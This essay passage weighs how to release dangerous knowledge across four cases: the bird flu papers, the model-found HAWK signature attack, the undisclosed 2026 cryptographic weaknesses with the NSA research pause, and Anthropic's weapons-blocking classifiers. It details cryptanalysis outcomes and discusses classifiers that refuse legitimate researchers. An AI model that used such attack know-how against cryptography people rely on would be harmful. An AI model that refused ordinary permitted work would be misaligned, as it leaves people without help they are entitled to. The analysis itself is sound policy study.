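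The board met again in late March to consider revised versions. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board now thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had planned the meeting to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

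The first recommendation resembles a precautionary rule with a proportionate remedy. The board rejected full release because of its worst possible outcome, then looked for the alternative that kept the most benefit. The second recommendation is closer to a rough weighing of harms and benefits.

A change of rule isn't needed to explain the reversal, though. In the worked case, expected value favors full release up to a chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 300, or about 1 in 83 if limited release is impossible. Someone whose view of the danger had not changed at all could therefore have supported redaction in December and publication in March. (The board did also revise its view of the danger, so the loss of the middle option is at most part of the story.)

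No known attack has used the papers. This is weak evidence about whether the decision was right, because we would almost certainly have seen no attack even if the added risk was 1 in 1,000. The benefits are also hard to establish. Laboratories have checked wild strains for the mutations, but virologists disagree about how well the mutations predict which viruses will spread between people.

Since 2012 the US government has tried to make the decision before the knowledge exists. It issued a policy on reviewing risky experiments in the same week as the board's second vote. It paused funding in 2014, then allowed the work again in December 2017 if a panel approved each project. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement.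 The deadline passed that September without a replacement. Reviewing proposals avoids having to recall a finished paper, but reviewers have to judge results before anyone has seen them.

### HAWK, a weakness that the public could know about

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was competing to become a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model took 60 hours to find a better attack on HAWK, which experts had missed in two years of review. For the small version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

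Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. On July 28 it released the full method and code that runs the attack, and notified the standards agency's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

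Nearly every rule would recommend publishing this result after a short delay. Nobody was using HAWK, so publication carried almost no risk of catastrophe, and the harm to avoid was that people might adopt a weak standard. The delay gave the designers and outside academics time to check the result, and the result lost very little of its value.

Checking a discovery can take far longer than making it. In the same project, the model spent about a week improving an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. An operator with many such discoveries may have to decide what to do with some of them before anyone knows whether they are correct.

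Anthropic ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that could do immediate real-world damage. It thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. The companies faced a similar situation within months.

### The weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". This does not rule out an immediate but narrow threat, such as a foreign government attacking a few valuable targets.

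The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum* cryptography, the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told these operators to remove several methods that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. The NSA doesn't state in its guidance that anyone has broken these methods, and it suggests 3,072-bit RSA, a larger version of an older method, as a stopgap. The same day, Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies supported a faster move, Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

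Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

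The two disclosures differ in ways that matter to almost any rule:

| | HAWK, July | Other weaknesses, December |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | None | Protects part of the internet |
| Available fix | Drop the scheme, or double its keys and lose much of its appeal | New standards exist, but moving to them takes years |
| Likely rediscovery | Possible for anyone who reviewed the public design with a strong model | Two companies had already found weaknesses separately |
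| What the public received | The full method and working code | A warning, without the algorithms or methods |

The December choice resembles limited release, which minimax regret recommends in the worked case. It also resembles one of the graduated options for safety research, releasing the repair without the attack. The companies could choose it because there was already a repair that did not reveal the weakness. The bird flu board had no equivalent, since the same mutations would help both a surveillance laboratory and an attacker.

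How long the method has to stay secret depends on how fast people move their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving theirs in the first half of 2027, but the US and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data* (2026). If the chance of a leak or a rediscovery were 5 percent a month, an invented figure, the method would have a 30 percent chance of getting out by the end of June 2027 and a 92 percent chance by the start of 2031. Limited release would then protect companies that moved early reasonably well, but most others badly.

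It is already too late to protect some data by switching to new methods. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in the hope of decrypting it later. If the weaknesses affect the methods that keep this information secret, anyone who has recorded old messages could read them once the attack becomes known, even after every system has switched. Forged signatures are less of a problem because people can stop accepting the old kind of signature.

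### What secrecy gave away, and what it cost

A warning without details still contains information. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) describes several attempts to work out the missing details. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing something similar from a source he trusted. They may be wrong, but a hostile government can read the same guidance. It now also knows that a weakness exists and that AI models can find it, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard.

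Most people learned too little to act on. The standards agency NIST announced on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but named no affected algorithm. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised assuming that the two main methods behind web encryption were affected, while a former NSA official urged calm. Soghoian argues that this uncertainty encourages rushed upgrades, which are more expensive than planned ones and can take down important systems. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price after the announcement.

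The companies therefore accepted a tradeoff by not naming the affected algorithms. Naming them would have helped ordinary operators decide what to replace first, but it would also have helped attackers decide where to look. Keeping the names secret gave little protection if specialists had already guessed them correctly.

### Should the research itself stop?

The NSA also reportedly asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research. All three did, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed people. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that all of them complied, and the companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The two unnamed people said the NSA has also proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive work and giving the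 agency a first look at significant findings.

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear, among other things, that China could steal the work. He also reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, the knowledge would be most dangerous in the hands of a government that had the computers to use it, and it could leak through the companies' own vetted staff or their servers.

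Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, argued against slowing the research in her paper *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully. But she argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her in their joint statement and added that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

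Soghoian, quoted by Geo News, makes the same point more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the unnamed sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough, because the companies may still be ahead in this field and theft could also have erased the lead.

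In the worked case's terms, the two sides disagree about two cells and how likely they are. The NSA reportedly fears a leak from limited release, while Goldwasser's argument is about what happens in the race state if the defenders know nothing. Neither side has published an estimate of either danger.

Goldwasser's argument is stronger for mathematics that several groups are already close to discovering. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not revealed whether they found the same ones. Stopping the work would be easier to defend if a discovery depended on one company's model and no repair was foreseeable.

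The replacement standards also need testing, which a broad pause could prevent. On November 30 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. The cryptographers found it interesting but no threat to anything in use. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices." If the pause covers this kind of work, some of the people best equipped to test the new cryptography will be unable to do so while defenders are adopting it. A narrower restriction, on attacks against methods that people already use and cannot quickly replace, would interfere less with this testing.

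The pause resembles maximin if the NSA was mainly guarding against theft. But an expected-value calculation could also lead to a pause if theft seemed likely and foreign rediscovery slow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued instead that the government has the right to decide who sees such work and when. That is a claim about authority, and none of the decision rules establishes who has that authority or removes the need for it.

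### The safeguards of May 2025

The third case concerns a whole class of answers. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model and for the first time applied what it calls AI Safety Level 3. This level is for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule the danger out, as it had for every earlier model. It called the step precautionary and provisional. In one small trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent on average, about 2.5 times the 25 percent average for those with only the internet. Someone with a written plan is still far from having a weapon.

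Anthropic released the model to everyone but blocked one narrow class of answers. It could instead have released the model with its older safeguards, held it back until better trials were finished, or kept it for a few customers. Separate AI programs called *classifiers* checked conversations for weapons-related content in real time, and vetted users with legitimate scientific work could get exemptions. Anthropic also tightened security to make the model harder to steal. Because the block was narrow, most users got nearly all of the model's benefit, which they would not have had if Anthropic had withheld or delayed it.

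This is a precautionary rule in the sense used earlier, with an unusual combination of a strict evidence condition and a mild remedy. The rule applies whenever the developer fails to rule out the danger. Steel's requirement of proportion allows this combination, and the rule avoids Sunstein's objection fairly well, since blocking a question about weapons seldom exposes anybody to a comparable danger. The exception would be blocking a vaccine developer who needs the answer and has no exemption.

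These programs did have drawbacks for legitimate users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers about an earlier version, reported that it raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by about 24 percent. By September 2025 Anthropic had cut mistaken blocks to a tenth of their original rate. A version described in January 2026 refused about 0.05 percent of traffic.

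Even that rate means 500,000 refusals per billion requests. They are also unevenly distributed, since a virologist may be refused every week and a lawyer never. The refusal rate among biologists would better indicate how much the classifier hinders research, and the value of the research it interrupted would be a better measure still.

Later evidence hasn't settled whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial that same summer and found no clear benefit from AI, but Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on computer-based tasks. Anthropic had to act before either result existed. Someone who cared only about laboratory skill would conclude from the first result that Anthropic had been too cautious, but that result is less reassuring now that the models of 2026 are more accurate.

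The provisional step became normal practice. Anthropic applied the same level to later models, and in July 2025 OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, also without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that it could no longer use quick tests to make a strong case that a model's biological risk was low, but it could not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Precautions that apply whenever a risk can't be ruled out are hard to lift, because the risk becomes harder to rule out with each more capable model. The burden on users eased mainly because classifiers improved.

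### The numbers that nobody published

The people deciding in these cases did not publish a probability of catastrophe. The bird flu board compared harms with benefits in words, Anthropic published test scores, and the agencies referred to an immediate and widespread threat. Withholding a number is sometimes reasonable, since an exact figure for the cryptographic danger might reveal how advanced the attack is. But a group can still use a number privately, and unless it publishes one, outsiders can't tell whether its members disagreed about the danger or about how much danger to accept.

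Limited release is the most common choice in these cases. The board recommended it first, the companies used it for the cryptographic weaknesses, and Anthropic used it for answers about weapons. This pattern may partly reflect which cases become public. Complete withholding leaves little public record, and the discussions about cryptography stayed secret for months. VandeHei also reports that the US government has rejected or pulled back several AI models without announcing it. There may be many decisions to withhold that outsiders have been unable to examine.

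The cases also show how much limited release depends on practical arrangements. Limited release failed in 2012 because no lawful way existed to choose the recipients. It worked better in 2025 because one company controlled both the model and the list of exempt users. For the December weaknesses, it will work only if enough people change their systems before the method gets out.

The benefits that people gave up received much less attention than the dangers. Anthropic's count of mistaken refusals comes closest to accounting for them, but it measures only how often users lost an answer, not what the answer was worth. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the paused cryptography research.

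The bird flu board could have made a rough comparison without forecasting what terrorists might do. Suppose it had guessed that publishing the details would save 1,000 lives through better surveillance, and that a deliberate pandemic would kill 10 million people. By expected value, secrecy would have been worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of that pandemic by more than 1 in 10,000. Both numbers are invented, and 10 million could be far too low if the distribution of pandemic deaths has a fat tail. But before voting, the board's members could have debated each number, and then whether secrecy would lower the chance by more than 1 in 10,000.
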